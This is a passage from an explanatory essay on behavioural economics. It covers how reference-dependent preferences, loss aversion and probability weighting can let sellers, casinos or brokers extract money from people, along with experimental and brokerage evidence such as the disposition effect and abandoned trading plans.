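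The most she will pay also depends on the price she expected. If she was sure of buying at price P, she will pay up to 100 + P/2 dollars when the actual price turns out higher. For example, she will pay up to $120 if she expected to pay $40, but only $100 if she expected to pay nothing. Kőszegi and Rabin call this the comparison effect.

Some car dealers use both effects by promising a very low price and raising it once the customer is used to the idea of buying. A dealer who promises something worth $100 for $80 can then charge up to $140. This trick relies on a false promise, so it gives little reason to criticize the buyer's preferences. Heidhues and Kőszegi found a way to overcharge the buyer without a false promise.

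### Occasional sale prices

In Heidhues and Kőszegi (2014), in *Regular prices and sales*, a monopolist announces a set of prices and their probabilities. The shopper makes her preferred plan, and only then does she learn the day's price. Suppose a shop charges $50 for the $100 shoes a quarter of the time and $130 the rest of the time:

| Plan | Average consumption utility | Average gain-loss utility | Total | Will she carry it out? |
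|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never buy | 0 | 0 | 0 | no |
| Buy only at $50 | 12.50 | −56.25 | −43.75 | yes |
| Buy at either price | −10 | −30 | −40 | yes |

Her best plan would be never to buy, but she can't expect to follow it. Even if she expected not to buy, she would be indifferent about buying at $50, and in the model an indifferent shopper buys. She knows this, so she has to expect at least a one-in-four chance of getting the shoes. If she plans to buy only at $50, she faces a three-in-four chance of going without them. Buying at $130 as well removes that risk and leaves only the price uncertain. She therefore plans to buy at either price, and pays $110 on average for shoes worth $100.

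The monopolist can earn even more by spreading the sale over many prices, each with a small probability. Once the shopper expects to buy at $50, she cannot credibly refuse a slightly higher price, and once she expects to buy at that price too, she cannot refuse one slightly higher again. With η = 1 and λ = 3, Heidhues and Kőszegi's most profitable scheme has sale prices spread between 50 and about 81 per cent of the good's value, plus one regular price well above its value.

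In a variant of their model, money losses weigh no more than money gains. The shopper then pays up to 100(1 + q) dollars if she expected to buy with probability q. Suppose the shop charges $100, $110, $120 and so on up to $190, each a tenth of the time. She will buy at $100 even if she expected not to buy, so her chance of buying is at least one in ten, and she will also buy at $110. That raises her chance to at least two in ten, so she will buy at $120, and so on up to $190. Her only credible plan is to buy at every price. She pays $145 on average and never less than the shoes are worth to her.

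Neither scheme is a money pump. The shopper gets a bargain at $50 and breaks even at $100 in the variant, so she is never certain to lose, and she also gets the shoes. But she would have been better off if she could have ruled out buying them beforehand. Foresight doesn't help, because she already foresees every price and her own response to it. Her expectations are already fixed when she decides whether to buy, so she ignores the harm that her willingness to buy did by raising them.

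The scheme also requires the shop to commit itself to its announced prices, because once the shopper expects to buy, the shop would rather not offer the sale price. If two shops with equal costs compete for her before she forms her expectations, both charge a steady price equal to cost, since she would avoid any shop that manipulated her. She is also protected if finding out the day's price takes more than $50 worth of effort, because she can then credibly plan to stay at home.

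Supermarket prices roughly match the model's predictions, with frequent short sales and regular prices that change about once a year. But stores have other reasons for sales, such as attracting customers who would not pay the regular price. Heidhues and Kőszegi know of no compelling evidence on how much their mechanism matters compared with these.

### Bargains in short supply

A shop can create the same uncertainty with fixed prices if it runs out of the cheap item. On Black Friday in 2011, the American chain Best Buy advertised a limited number of 50-inch televisions for $599.99, and a similar lower-resolution set for $799.99. Rosato (2012) explains in *Selling Substitute Goods to Loss-Averse Consumers* why a shop might discount the better product.

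In his example, scaled to round numbers, every shopper values a better television at $120 and a basic one at $80. The shop sells the better set for $60, but has only enough for a quarter of its customers, and sells the basic set for $120. Shoppers can't refuse the better set at half its value, so they must expect to buy it if they can. A shopper who arrives after the better sets sell out can then pay $120 for the basic set or go home with nothing.

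If she plans to buy only the bargain, her average utility is 15 − 67.50 = −52.50. If she plans to buy whichever set is available, it is also −15 − 37.50 = −52.50. The second plan costs more but removes the risk of having no television. In Rosato's draft the second plan is strictly better, but only because the draft weights gain-loss utility by 9/16, where its own formulas give 3/8. Cutting the price of the basic set to $119 would make the second plan strictly better, which favours the shop.

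Shoppers pay $105 on average for televisions worth $90 to them. If the better set costs the shop $72 and the basic one $40, the shop loses $12 on every bargain but makes $57 per customer overall. It would make only $48 per customer by selling everyone the better set for $120.

This isn't a money pump either, since a quarter of the shoppers get a $120 television for half its value. But as with the random prices, every shopper would have preferred, before the sale, to rule out buying anything. Disclosure doesn't protect them, since they already know their exact chances. American rules on bait advertising let a shop stock too few of an advertised item if it clearly says so. Rosato argues that this rule could even harm shoppers, because an honest announcement of limited stock creates the damaging expectations.

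In the studies Rosato reviews, between 30 and 80 per cent of customers were willing to buy a substitute in the same store when an item ran out. Two studies found them more willing if the missing item had been on sale or the shop had announced limited supplies. That fits his account, but some customers may have wanted to avoid a second trip.

### Managing one's own expectations

A given outcome feels better to someone who expected less, so an agent with these preferences has a reason to keep its expectations low. To do so, it has to change the offers it will face or bind itself in advance, because planning to refuse an offer won't lower its expectations if it knows it would accept.

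Kőszegi and Rabin show that a shopper may be better off avoiding a shop even when its prices are low. Suppose the $100 shoes are equally likely to be free or to cost $50. The shopper's only credible plan is to buy at both prices, and her average utility is 75 − 12.5(λ − 1). If λ is above 7, this is negative, because the prospect of paying $50 for shoes she might have got for free outweighs the average saving of $75. She would then be better off if she could not buy the shoes at all.

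An exploiter can also charge people to avoid an offer they don't want to face. Suppose the shop that charges $50 or $130 tells the shopper that it will stay closed next month if she signs a contract today to pay it $39 then. By the time she pays, she will expect to, so the payment won't feel like a loss, and signing is worth −39 to her. Letting the shop open is worth −40, so she signs and ends up with $39 less and no shoes.

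This is a money pump in the strict sense, because she pays for something she could have had for nothing. It resembles the dean's revised scheme, in which the candidate paid to keep the post he already had. The shop's threat to open is credible because opening is profitable. If the shoes cost the shop more than $71, it prefers the fee to a sale. She could escape the pump by committing, at no charge, to stay away.

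Committing early can be valuable in other ways. Kőszegi and Rabin's *Reference-Dependent Risk Attitudes* (2007) distinguishes decisions made just before the outcome, when expectations are already fixed, from commitments made long before it, which shape expectations. Suppose a driver faces an even chance of a $100 repair bill, and an insurer will cover it for $80. If she commits early to insure, her utility is −80, compared with −100 if she expects to run the risk. But if she expects to pay the $80 and can still back out at the last minute, backing out gives her −40 on average. She would back out, so she cannot credibly plan to insure, and she is better off if the insurer makes her commit early.

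The same arithmetic can make early commitment harmful. If the chance of the $100 bill is three in four, running the risk is worth −75 − 37.50 = −112.50 to her. She would therefore commit to paying $110 for insurance, which is certain to leave her worse off than keeping the risk. An insurer could exploit her this way. People do overpay for insurance, but hardly anyone would pay $110 to avoid a bill that can't exceed $100, so the example is also a reason to doubt the model with these weights.

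News can also make an agent worse off on average. *Reference-Dependent Consumption Plans* (Kőszegi and Rabin, 2009) describes people who react to changes in their beliefs about present and future consumption, and for whom bad news hurts more than good news pleases. Suppose an agent has an even chance of a $100 prize, and every change in its beliefs counts equally, with gains weighted 1 and losses 3. If it hears the result all at once, its average gain-loss utility is −50. If it first gets a hint that moves its chance to 75 or 25 per cent, the hint lowers its utility by 25 on average and the final result lowers it by another 37.50, for a total of −62.50. The agent would commit to paying up to $12.50 to avoid the hint, even though the hint can't affect anything it does.

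In the full model, people may care more about news of imminent consumption than about news of consumption in the distant future. They may then spend too much early on to give themselves pleasant surprises, and put off cutting back after a surprise loss. A lender could profit from either habit. But wealth softens the effect of bad news, so the model also gives people a reason to save as a precaution.

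### Do expectations set people's reference points?

Abeler, Falk and colleagues (2009), in *Reference Points and Effort Provision*, tested the idea by paying students to count zeros in tables of 150 digits. Each student could stop at any time within an hour and earned 20 cents per correct table. Before starting, the student chose one of two sealed envelopes. One contained a card awarding the accumulated earnings, and the other a card awarding a fixed sum. The fixed sum was 3 euros for one group of 60 students and 7 euros for another.

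The fixed sum should not affect someone who weighs only the money for an extra table against the effort, because it is the same however much he works. But someone who compares his pay with what he might have received has a reason to bring his earnings close to the fixed sum. The students behaved this way:

| | Fixed sum of 3 euros | Fixed sum of 7 euros |
|---|---|---|
| Average earnings on stopping | 7.37 euros | 9.22 euros |
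| Stopped at exactly 3 euros | 15.0% | 1.7% |
| Stopped at exactly 7 euros | 3.3% | 16.7% |

Abeler and colleagues checked whether students had stopped at 3 euros only because that figure appeared repeatedly in the instructions. They gave another 60 students their accumulated earnings for certain, plus an even chance of 3 euros more. The figure appeared just as often in these instructions, but only 3.3 per cent of the students stopped at 3 euros.

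An employer could not have profited from the effect. Raising the fixed sum from 3 to 7 euros costs an average of 2 euros per worker, plus about 0.93 euros in pay for the extra work. The employer gets about nine more tables per worker, at roughly 32 cents each. Without the higher fixed sum, an extra table costs only 10 cents on average, because workers receive their 20 cents per table only half the time.

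Experiments on trading are less consistent. Ownership experiments such as Knetsch's cannot show whether reference points come from ownership or expectations, because people who receive a mug usually expect to keep it. Kőszegi and Rabin argue that experienced card traders show little attachment to their cards because they expect to sell them. Keith Ericson and Andreas Fuster varied expectations directly in 2011. People who had expected a lower chance of being able to exchange an item were more likely to keep it. In a second experiment, as Heidhues and Kőszegi report, people who had expected an 80 to 90 per cent chance of being able to get an object would pay 20 to 30 per cent more for it than people who had expected a 10 to 20 per cent chance.

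This effect is much smaller than in the shoe examples, where the same change in the chance of free shoes would raise the shopper's highest price by at least half. A similar experiment by Alec Smith in 2008 did not find the effect. Ori Heffetz and John List, whose 2011 study Rosato cites, found no evidence that expectations alone contribute to the endowment effect. A seller who relies on expectations alone may therefore have only a small effect on some customers and none on others.

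## Selling lotteries and repeated gambles to prospect-theory agents

A moving reference point can make an agent that follows prospect theory lose money, but so can probability weighting, even if the reference point never moves. Probability weighting makes small chances of large gains unusually attractive, so a seller can overcharge the agent for a single lottery ticket or keep it gambling long after it planned to stop.

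### The weighting formula

In 1992, Tversky and Kahneman revised their theory and called the new version cumulative prospect theory. It replaces a probability p with a decision weight:

w(p) = p^δ / (p^δ + (1 − p)^δ)^(1/δ)

They estimated δ at 0.61 for gains and 0.69 for losses. If δ were 1, every weight would equal its probability. At 0.61, a 1 in 1,000 chance gets a weight of 0.0145, over fourteen times its probability, while an even chance gets only 0.42. When a gamble has several possible gains, the formula applies to the chance of gaining at least a given amount, and for losses to the chance of losing at least a given amount. The 1992 value function is v(x) = x^0.88 for gains and v(x) = −2.25(−x)^0.88 for losses.

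The weights help to explain why the same people buy both lottery tickets and insurance. Many prefer a 1-in-1,000 chance of $5,000 to a sure $5, but would rather lose $5 for certain than face a 1-in-1,000 chance of losing $5,000. Barberis (2009), in *A Model of Casino Gambling*, stresses that the weights are not mistaken beliefs. The agent knows that its chance is 1 in 1,000, so a seller can profit from the weights without knowing anything the agent doesn't.

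### Unlimited expected profit from one ticket

Suppose a ticket costs t and gives a 1-in-1,000 chance of a prize G. The buyer gains G − t if she wins and loses t otherwise. With the 1992 estimates, she buys if

0.0145 × (G − t)^0.88 > 0.988 × 2.25 × t^0.88

where 0.988 is the weight on the 999-in-1,000 chance of losing. The prize has to be about 307t. A ticket with that prize is worth about 0.31t on average, so the seller expects to keep 0.69t. Longer odds are more profitable still:

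| Chance of winning | Weight | Smallest prize she accepts for a $1 ticket | Average value of the ticket |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 0.186 | $13.70 | $1.37 |
| 1 in 100 | 0.055 | $64 | $0.64 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.0145 | $307 | $0.31 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.00022 | $36,000 | $0.04 |

At odds of 1 in 10, the seller would lose money, because the extra weight on winning is too small to make up for loss aversion.

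The seller can also raise the stake. Multiplying the ticket price and the prize by the same number scales both sides of the inequality equally, so a buyer who accepts a $1 ticket with a $307 prize also accepts a $1,000 ticket with a $307,000 prize. The seller's expected profit rises from 69 cents to about $690, and under this formula it has no upper limit.

Azevedo and Gottlieb (2012), in *Risk-neutral firms can extract unbounded profits from consumers with prospect theory preferences*, prove that this problem is general. Under conditions that virtually all functional forms in the literature satisfy, a firm that cares only about average profit can extract as much expected value as it likes. For any lottery, there is another that both the firm and the consumer prefer. If the prize is 310 times the stake, for example, doubling both amounts doubles the firm's expected profit and makes the ticket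 84 per cent more valuable to the buyer. A monopolist therefore has no best offer, and competing firms have no equilibrium, so the theorem that protected Laibson and Yariv's consumers does not apply.

The theorem establishes only an expected loss, since one buyer in a thousand ends up well ahead. A buyer who judges each ticket on its own and buys 1,000 of the $1 tickets needs at least four wins to come out ahead, and has about a 2 per cent chance of getting them. Foresight doesn't protect her from buying a single ticket, because she has no later choice to foresee.

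### Two routes to unlimited profit

Probability weighting alone is enough to produce this result, as Liu, Miller and Psomas show in *Risk Robust Mechanism Design for a Prospect Theoretic Buyer*. Their buyer values every dollar gained or lost equally, and the reference point makes no difference. If she treats a 1-in-1,000 chance as 1 in 500, she will pay $1 for a lottery ticket with a 1-in-1,000 chance of winning slightly over $500, though the ticket is worth only about 50 cents on average. If the price and the prize are both a million times larger, she loses about $500,000 on average.

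Diminishing sensitivity to losses can also be enough. Hinnosaar (2016), in *On the impossibility of protecting risk-takers*, considers buyers for whom the pain of a loss, divided by its size, shrinks towards zero as the loss grows. The 1992 value function has this property. A buyer with this value function who takes probabilities at face value and would enjoy a lamp as much as gaining $100 would pay only about $40 for it outright, because of loss aversion. But she would accept the lamp in exchange for a 1-in-7,500 chance of having to pay $1 million, which would cost her $133 on average. The seller can raise that average without limit by making the possible payment larger and less likely.

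Hinnosaar shows that a seller can make such offers without running a lottery. In his auction, the highest bidder wins and pays either nothing or a huge sum, depending on the second-highest bid. He knows of no seller who uses it, and he notes that nobody can test such offers in experiments. He compares them with going without health insurance, which usually saves money and occasionally leads to bankruptcy. Many buyers would find the offer less attractive, however, because they would overweight the small chance of a ruinous bill.

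The two causes call for different protections. Liu and colleagues assume that every dollar counts equally and that the seller must deliver a definite set of goods for a payment that may be random but is never negative. They prove that simple fixed prices then earn at least a fixed fraction of the most the seller could make. A ban on cash prizes therefore limits the seller's profit from probability weighting alone, but not the profit from Hinnosaar's auction, which pays no prizes. In practice, profit from both that auction and lottery tickets is limited by what buyers can pay, since a woman with $1,000 can lose only $1,000, whatever the formula gives for a $1 million ticket.

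### A gambler who abandons his plan

In Barberis's model, a gambler may make a short series of even bets and leave whenever he likes. He judges his total winnings or losses against the money he brought. The bets are fair, so neither he nor the casino expects to profit. Loss aversion makes a single bet unattractive, but the right plan for when to leave can turn several bets into something like a lottery ticket.

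For example, suppose a gambler has δ equal to 0.5, weighs losses 1.5 times as much as gains, and has no diminishing sensitivity. An even chance gets a weight of 0.354. A single even-chance bet to win or lose $10 has a value of 3.54 − 5.30 = −1.77, so he would refuse it. But if he can make up to five of these bets and plans to leave as soon as he loses one, he has an even chance of finishing $10 down and a 1-in-32 chance of finishing $50 up, with smaller gains or nothing in between. Applying the weights to all these outcomes gives the plan a value of 3.81, so he enters the casino.

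He does not stick to the plan:

- If he wins the first four bets, he is $40 up. The last bet would leave him with a gain of $30 or $50, which has a value of 37.1, so he takes his $40 and leaves.
- If he loses the first bet, he is $10 down, which has a value of −15. Another bet would leave him either $20 down or level, which has a value of −10.6, so he plays on.

At first, the gambler finds the prospect of five straight wins attractive because he gives its 1-in-32 chance a weight of 0.131, over four times its probability. After four wins, he needs only one more, but he underweights that even chance. When he is behind, he also underweights the even chance of losing more.

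The gambler's reference point stays at his starting wealth. *From Time-inconsistency to Time-consistency for Optimal Stopping Problems* (2024) also uses a fixed reference point and traces the inconsistency to probability weighting. *When to Quit Gambling, if You Must!* (2021) likewise describes a naive gambler who never stops while behind, and also attributes the gap between his plan and his behaviour to probability weighting.

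Barberis finds that a sophisticated gambler who cannot commit to a plan almost always stays out of the casino. He knows that he would leave early when winning and play on when losing, risking a large loss for a modest gain. A sophisticated gambler who can commit may do so by bringing only a little cash and leaving his bank card at home. Barberis suggests that the model also explains why casinos give free meals and rooms to people who are winning, since they would otherwise leave.

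With fair bets, the naive gambler changes his plan but loses nothing on average. However, an exploiter can turn the same change of mind into a certain loss. Suppose the gambler holds a ticket that pays $40 if a 1-in-16 draw succeeds. For $1, the exploiter will exchange it for a ticket that gives an even chance of $100 if the same draw succeeds. The new ticket has a 1-in-32 chance of winning, which he overweights. He values it at 11.9 even after the fee, and the old one at 6.7, so he swaps.

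If the draw succeeds, he has an even chance of $100, which he now underweights, so he pays another $1 to swap back and collect the $40. He ends up $2 poorer than if he had kept his original ticket. If the draw fails, both tickets are worthless and he is $1 poorer. This is a money pump with a fixed reference point, although a sophisticated gambler would avoid it by foreseeing the swap back.

### Why a naive gambler may never stop

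Barberis's gambler eventually stops because he runs out of bets. Ebert and Strack prove in *Until the Bitter End* that a naive prospect-theory agent never stops if it always has access to small, suitably skewed gambles. Their agent holds an investment, or a stake in a casino, whose value fluctuates continuously. At each moment, the agent stops only if no available plan is better than stopping at once.

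The proof begins with a single gamble. At every level of wealth, the agent wants to take some small fair bet with a low chance of a relatively large gain and a high chance of a small loss. This requires two assumptions. The value function must have no infinitely sharp kinks, so let λ be the largest ratio between its slope just below any point and its slope just above. Probability weighting must also be strong enough relative to loss aversion, in the sense that for at least one probability p:

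w⁺(p) > λp/(1 − p + λp) and w⁻(1 − p) < (1 − p)/(1 − p + λp)

Here w⁺ is the weighting function for gains and w⁻ the one for losses. The first condition holds if the agent overweights a small chance of a gain enough, and the second if it underweights a large chance of a loss enough. With the 1992 weights, a λ of 2.25 and a p of 5 per cent, both hold, since the weight on the gain is 0.132, above the required 0.106, and the weight on the loss is 0.850, below the required 0.894. Ebert and Strack find that the chance of winning can be as high as 7.2 per cent with the 1992 estimates, so the bets need not be extreme long shots. The 1992 value function violates the condition on kinks because its slope becomes infinite at the reference point, but Ebert and Strack obtain similar results for it separately.

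In the second part of the proof, the agent creates such a bet by choosing when to stop. Say its investment is worth $100, is as likely to rise as to fall, and moves without jumps. If the agent plans to sell at $99 or $119, whichever comes first, it has a 5 per cent chance of gaining $19 and a 95 per cent chance of losing $1. Suppose that losses count 2.25 times as much as gains and there is no diminishing sensitivity. The plan then has a value of about 0.59, so the agent holds on. If the price falls to $99, a new plan to sell at $98 or $118 looks better than selling as planned. At $98, the agent finds another such plan. If the price reaches $119 instead, a plan to sell at $118 or $138 is just as attractive.

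The argument works even if the investment loses money on average. Over short enough distances, random movements outweigh the downward trend, so the agent can make the odds almost fair by setting its two selling prices close enough together. By contrast, Ebert and Strack show that even strongly risk-seeking people would quit some sufficiently bad gambles if they didn't distort probabilities and their preferences were stable.

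A single bet, offered repeatedly, can also have this effect without continuous prices. An agent with the same preferences wants a bet with a 5 per cent chance of winning $15 and a 95 per cent chance of losing $1, at every level of wealth and from every reference point, even though it loses 20 cents per bet on average. If it starts with $100 and can keep betting while it has money, it goes broke after 500 bets on average. In Ebert and Strack's French roulette example, an agent with the 1992 preferences never stops betting on single numbers, which win 1 time in 37.

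In an unfavourable casino, the agent eventually goes bankrupt with probability 1, but as with the bonus and the squeeze, there is no date by which the loss is certain. The casino doesn't need to manipulate the agent, because the agent makes each new plan itself.

In another of Ebert and Strack's examples, an investor holds the right to make an investment at a fixed cost. If the cost is $100 and the investment is worth $120, he could make $20 at once. The investment's value is falling on average, but he always prefers some plan that involves waiting, so he never uses the right and gets nothing. He is certain to end up $20 worse off than if he had invested at once, even though nobody has traded with him.

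The result holds whether the reference point stays fixed or follows past outcomes, provided that the agent treats it as fixed each time they decide whether to stop. It does not cover Kőszegi and Rabin's agents, whose reference points depend on what they expect to do later. In the cases it covers, the endless gambling is caused by strong probability weighting in an agent who does not foresee their own changes of plan. A moving reference point is not the cause, because the agent would gamble endlessly even if the reference point never moved.

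### What would make the agent stop

Large, roughly even bets may not offer the agent enough skew. In Barberis's casino, the gambler needs several even bets to build up a small chance of a large win, and near the end too few bets remain. Ebert and Strack suggest that a similar limit would apply to someone playing blackjack for $10,000 a hand. But if a player can vary his stakes and continue indefinitely, symmetric bets may be enough to keep him gambling.

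*Randomized Strategies and Prospect Theory in a Dynamic Context* (2014) finds that letting a naive agent choose at random can also lead it to stop gambling voluntarily. For example, if its favourite plan is to toss a coin and leave on heads, it will sometimes leave straight away. Ebert and Strack allow only plans that depend on what has happened to the investment, so they exclude coin tosses.

Sophistication prevents the endless gambling but can also make the agent reject profitable investments. *Never, Ever Getting Started*, a later paper by Ebert and Strack, shows that under the empirically relevant versions of prospect theory, a sophisticated agent that cannot commit to a plan never gambles or invests at all, even when the expected gain is arbitrarily high.

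These results are also reasons to doubt the model. Real investors sell shares, and more readily after a rise than after a fall, whereas a naive agent that satisfies Ebert and Strack's assumptions would never sell in either case. Ebert and Strack regard this prediction as unrealistic. They mention a similar model by Vicky Henderson that leaves out probability weighting and makes reasonable predictions about trading. They also acknowledge that prospect theory is bound to produce strange results for very small probabilities, even with a single choice. This applies to the million-to-one ticket in the table above, whose price depends on extending an experimental formula to extreme odds.

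### What a moving reference point adds

A moving reference point can make an agent change its plans even without probability weighting or diminishing sensitivity. Suppose an investor weights outcomes by their actual probabilities and counts losses twice as much as gains. She is offered two bets in a row, each with an even chance of winning $160 or losing $100. One bet alone is worth 80 − 100 = −20 to her, so she would refuse it. The two together give her a one-in-four chance of gaining $320, an even chance of gaining $60 and a one-in-four chance of losing $200. That combination is worth 80 + 30 − 100 = 10, so she plans to make both bets.

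If her reference point stays at her starting wealth, she carries out the plan, because a win on the first bet would cushion a loss on the second, and after a loss on the first she could use the second to win the money back. If her reference point moves to her new wealth after the first bet, she evaluates the second bet on its own. A possible loss on it then counts in full, which gives the bet a value of −20, so she stops.

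By stopping early she passes up a bet worth $30 on average, but she has not been pumped. As with Barberis's gambler, an exploiter has to charge her for changing her mind. Suppose she has already agreed to make the first bet. The exploiter offers to add the second for $5, and she accepts, since the pair has a value of 3.75 to her after the fee, compared with −20 for the first bet alone. After the first bet, her reference point moves, and she pays another $5 to get out of the second. Whether she won or lost the first bet, she ends up $10 worse off than if she had made only that bet. With a fixed reference point, she would have kept the second bet and paid only the first fee.

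A sophisticated investor would foresee that she was going to drop the second bet, so she would not pay to add it. But if she is free to refuse both bets, she makes neither and gains nothing, because she knows she would make only the first, which is unattractive alone. A naive investor, who does not foresee that her reference point will move, can be pumped, but when nobody is exploiting her she makes one bet and gains $30 on average.

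Strub and Li (2020), in *Failing to Foresee the Updating of the Reference Point Leads to Time-Inconsistent Investment*, study this kind of failure in loss-averse investors who trade repeatedly. Previous work generally assumed that investors foresaw changes in their reference points. In *Dynamic trading with reference point adaptation and loss aversion*, Shi, Cui and colleagues had modelled how past gains and losses shift the reference point and so affect how much stock an investor holds. Strub and Li compare investors who foresee these shifts with investors who don't, under different rules for updating the reference point.

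SUSTech's summary, *Moris Simon Strub's paper published by Operations Research* (2020), lists the five strategies in the comparison. One investor fixes a plan at the start. Two foresee how their reference point will move, and the other two don't, so they choose again as it changes. In each pair, one investor updates recursively, which means deriving each new reference point from the previous one. When trading is frequent, four of the five soon move all their money into the risk-free asset and keep it there. Only the investor who neither foresees the changes nor updates recursively keeps some money in risky assets throughout.

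Strub and Li regard that strategy as the only realistic one, because actual investors keep holding risky assets. Their comparison supports the view that people fail to foresee how their reference points will move, but it shows only that investors change their plans, not that they lose money, either for certain or on average. The investor who keeps holding risky assets may even do better on average than the four who leave the market, if those assets pay more than the risk-free one.

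## Field evidence that reference dependence costs money

Brokerage records show that investors tend to sell their winning shares and keep their losing ones, which lowers their returns. The records also show that traders abandon their own plans in a predictable direction. A reference point could explain both habits, but there are competing explanations. In most of these cases, nobody is leading the investor through a series of trades.

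### Selling winners and keeping losers

In 1985, Hersh Shefrin and Meir Statman described the disposition effect, the tendency to sell investments too soon after they gain value and hold them too long after they lose it. Prospect theory suggests an explanation if the reference point is the purchase price. Suppose an investor bought two shares at $100 each, and one is now worth $120 and the other $80. Each is equally likely to rise or fall by another $20. With the square-root value function used earlier, selling the winner is worth 4.5 to her and holding it is worth 3.2, so she sells it. Selling the loser is worth −8.9 and holding it is worth −6.3, so she holds it.

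Terrance Odean tested for the effect in 1998, using the records of a discount broker's customers from January 1987 to December 1993. Ignatius (1999) describes the method in *Are Investors Reluctant to Realize Their Losses?*, a digest of Odean's paper of the same name. Odean reconstructed each customer's portfolio day by day and compared the price of each unsold share with the customer's average purchase price. He counted a paper gain if the day's whole price range lay above that average, and a paper loss if it lay below. He could then compare the rates at which investors sold winners and losers. Counting sales alone would have been misleading, because investors hold more winners in a rising market and would sell more of them even if they chose at random.

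Investors sold winners at a much higher rate than losers, except in December, when many sold losers to reduce their taxes. Neither a wish to rebalance portfolios nor the higher cost of trading low-priced shares seemed to explain the difference. The shares' later performance did not justify the habit, which reduced returns, especially in taxable accounts.

Taxes should push investors the other way, towards selling losers. Suppose an investor needs $1,000 and owns two holdings worth $1,000 each, one bought for $800 and the other for $1,200. With a 20 per cent tax on gains, selling the winner costs her $40 in tax. Selling the loser saves her $40 if she has other gains to set the loss against. She is therefore $80 better off this year if she sells the loser. Much of this benefit comes from deferring tax, since she will still have a taxable gain when she sells the winner, but paying later is usually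 better than paying now.

Barber, Lee and colleagues (2007) found that 84 per cent of Taiwanese investors sold winners faster than losers. Individuals, companies and securities dealers were reluctant to sell at a loss, but mutual funds and foreign investors, who together made less than 5 per cent of trades by value, were not.

### Beliefs and the pleasure of selling

Even without a reference point, an investor who expects prices to reverse would sell winners and keep losers. In experiments that Paul Andreassen published in 1988, people traded as if they expected short-term reversals. Odean's finding on later returns suggests that any such belief was wrong on average. But an investor can lose as much money from a wrong belief as from a reference-dependent preference, so returns alone are not enough to tell which one explains the trades.

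A 2008 experiment tested more directly whether the disposition effect comes from people's beliefs about prices or from how they value gains and losses. *Why Do Investors Sell Losers?* (Lee, Kräussl and colleagues, 2010) reports that participants did tend to expect losers to rise and winners to fall, but that the effect came mostly from the different values they placed on gains and losses.

Nicholas Barberis and Wei Xiong found that a standard prospect-theory model has difficulty reproducing Odean's selling rates, so the two-share example above may make the usual explanation look stronger than it is. They later proposed another explanation, realisation utility, in which investors still use the purchase price as a reference point but feel a gain or loss only when they sell.

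A broker could exploit that. Suppose a client's fund has risen from $100 to $110, and she enjoys selling at a gain so much that she will pay $1 to do it. The broker sells the fund, keeps $1, and puts the other $109 into an identical fund. Whatever happens to prices, she now has less than if she had done nothing, and the broker can repeat the offer after the next rise. This is a money pump, unless we count the pleasure of selling as something she bought.

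Taking gains may also mislead investors about their own skill. In *Disposed to Be Overconfident*, Gödker, Odean and Smeets (2026) found, both at a Dutch bank and in experiments, that investors who sold more often for a gain were overconfident about their investment ability. They suggest that people judge themselves by the gains and losses they have realized rather than by their whole portfolio. An investor who sells one share for a $20 gain and keeps another with a $50 loss could then think she is doing well when she is down $30 overall.

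### Plans that traders abandon

Odean had records of investors' trades but not of their plans. *Dynamic Inconsistency in Risky Choice* (Heimer, Iliewa and colleagues, 2025) compares the two, using data from an online broker that makes customers plan their exit from every position they open by setting a gain limit and a loss limit. The broker closes the position if the price reaches either limit. Until then, the trader can move the limits or close the position herself.

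In the 2023 draft, Heimer and colleagues analysed 187,521 traders and about 15.6 million positions opened between June 2013 and August 2015. Most were bets on exchange rates, usually made with a lot of borrowed money. Half the positions lasted no more than 3.6 hours, which leaves little time for news that would justify a change of plan.

Heimer and colleagues define a loss-exit plan as one where the trader's loss limit is closer to the opening price than her gain limit, such as accepting a 10 per cent loss for the chance of a 20 per cent gain. A gain-exit plan is the reverse. In their data, 46 per cent of traders used loss-exit plans most often and 32 per cent used gain-exit plans most often. The other 22 per cent usually set both limits at the same distance from the opening price, which was the broker's default.

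Once prices moved, traders did the opposite of a loss-exit plan. They most often moved the loss limit further away when they were losing, and closed the position before it reached the gain limit when they were winning. After allowing for borrowing, the median position opened with a gain limit 3.94 percentage points larger than its loss limit, and closed with a loss limit 5.46 points larger than its gain limit. Fewer than 40 per cent of positions closed at a loss, but the losses were much larger than the gains.

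Changing the plan did not necessarily make the average result worse. If a price is as likely to rise as to fall by the same amount, no exit rule changes the average profit before costs. The traders gave up a plan that risked small losses for the chance of a large gain. Active private traders lose money on average in this market, so they lose more by staying in longer, but so would someone who had planned to stay in from the start.

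The traders may also have had mistaken beliefs about where prices were going. To rule this out, Heimer and colleagues ran experiments with 2,621 people in total, using bets whose odds everyone knew. In each round of the main experiment, participants could keep 50 cents or stake it on an even chance of doubling it or losing it. The 295 participants faced one of three versions:

- 97 people could make a single bet.
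- 99 people could make up to 26 bets and stop whenever they liked.
- 99 people could make up to 26 bets, but first set gain and loss limits that they could not change.

Among those who set binding limits and chose to bet, 84.0 per cent had a loss-exit plan and only 7.4 per cent a gain-exit plan. Their gain limit was on average more than three times their loss limit. The people who were free to stop behaved differently. They were over 20 percentage points more likely to continue after losing the first bet than after winning it. The results for those who chose to bet differed accordingly:

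| | Following binding plans (simulated) | Free to stop at any time |
|---|---|---|
| Finished behind | 48.6% | 35.8% |
| Finished ahead | 39.5% | 48.1% |

The people who were free to stop finished ahead more often, but neither group could expect to make or lose money because every bet was fair. The experiment is good evidence of dynamic inconsistency but not of a monetary loss.

### Whether the reference point moved

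Heimer and colleagues find that a fixed reference point fits their results better than one that moves between bets, though a moving one could also lead people to change their plans. The pattern matches Barberis's casino gambler, who abandons his plan because of probability weighting while his reference point stays at his starting wealth. Heimer and colleagues argue that diminishing sensitivity also contributes, by making people cautious when they are ahead and willing to gamble when they are behind.

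Their results do not fit a model in which people merely fail to foresee that their reference point will move, as Strub and Li's naive investors do, or one in which people judge each bet separately from earlier results. This makes it hard to cite these traders as victims of a moving threshold, because the best evidence of investors abandoning their plans suggests that the threshold mostly stayed where it was.

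Salience theory, in which people give extra weight to outcomes that stand out, is another candidate explanation. *Optimal Stopping in a Dynamic Salience Model* (2023) derives loss-exit plans from it. A naive agent in this model also takes gambles that lose money on average, but it stops if the odds are bad enough, whereas Ebert and Strack's naive agent never stops.

It is also unclear whether the plan or the later conduct was the mistake. To find out, Heimer and colleagues let another 160 people learn the result of their first bet, then asked for the most they were willing to gain or lose in total. These people had the same choices as before, but the question drew attention to the final result. Their gain limits were again nearly three times their loss limits, and winning or losing the first bet made no significant difference. Heimer and colleagues therefore treat the original plan as the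 better guide to what people want.

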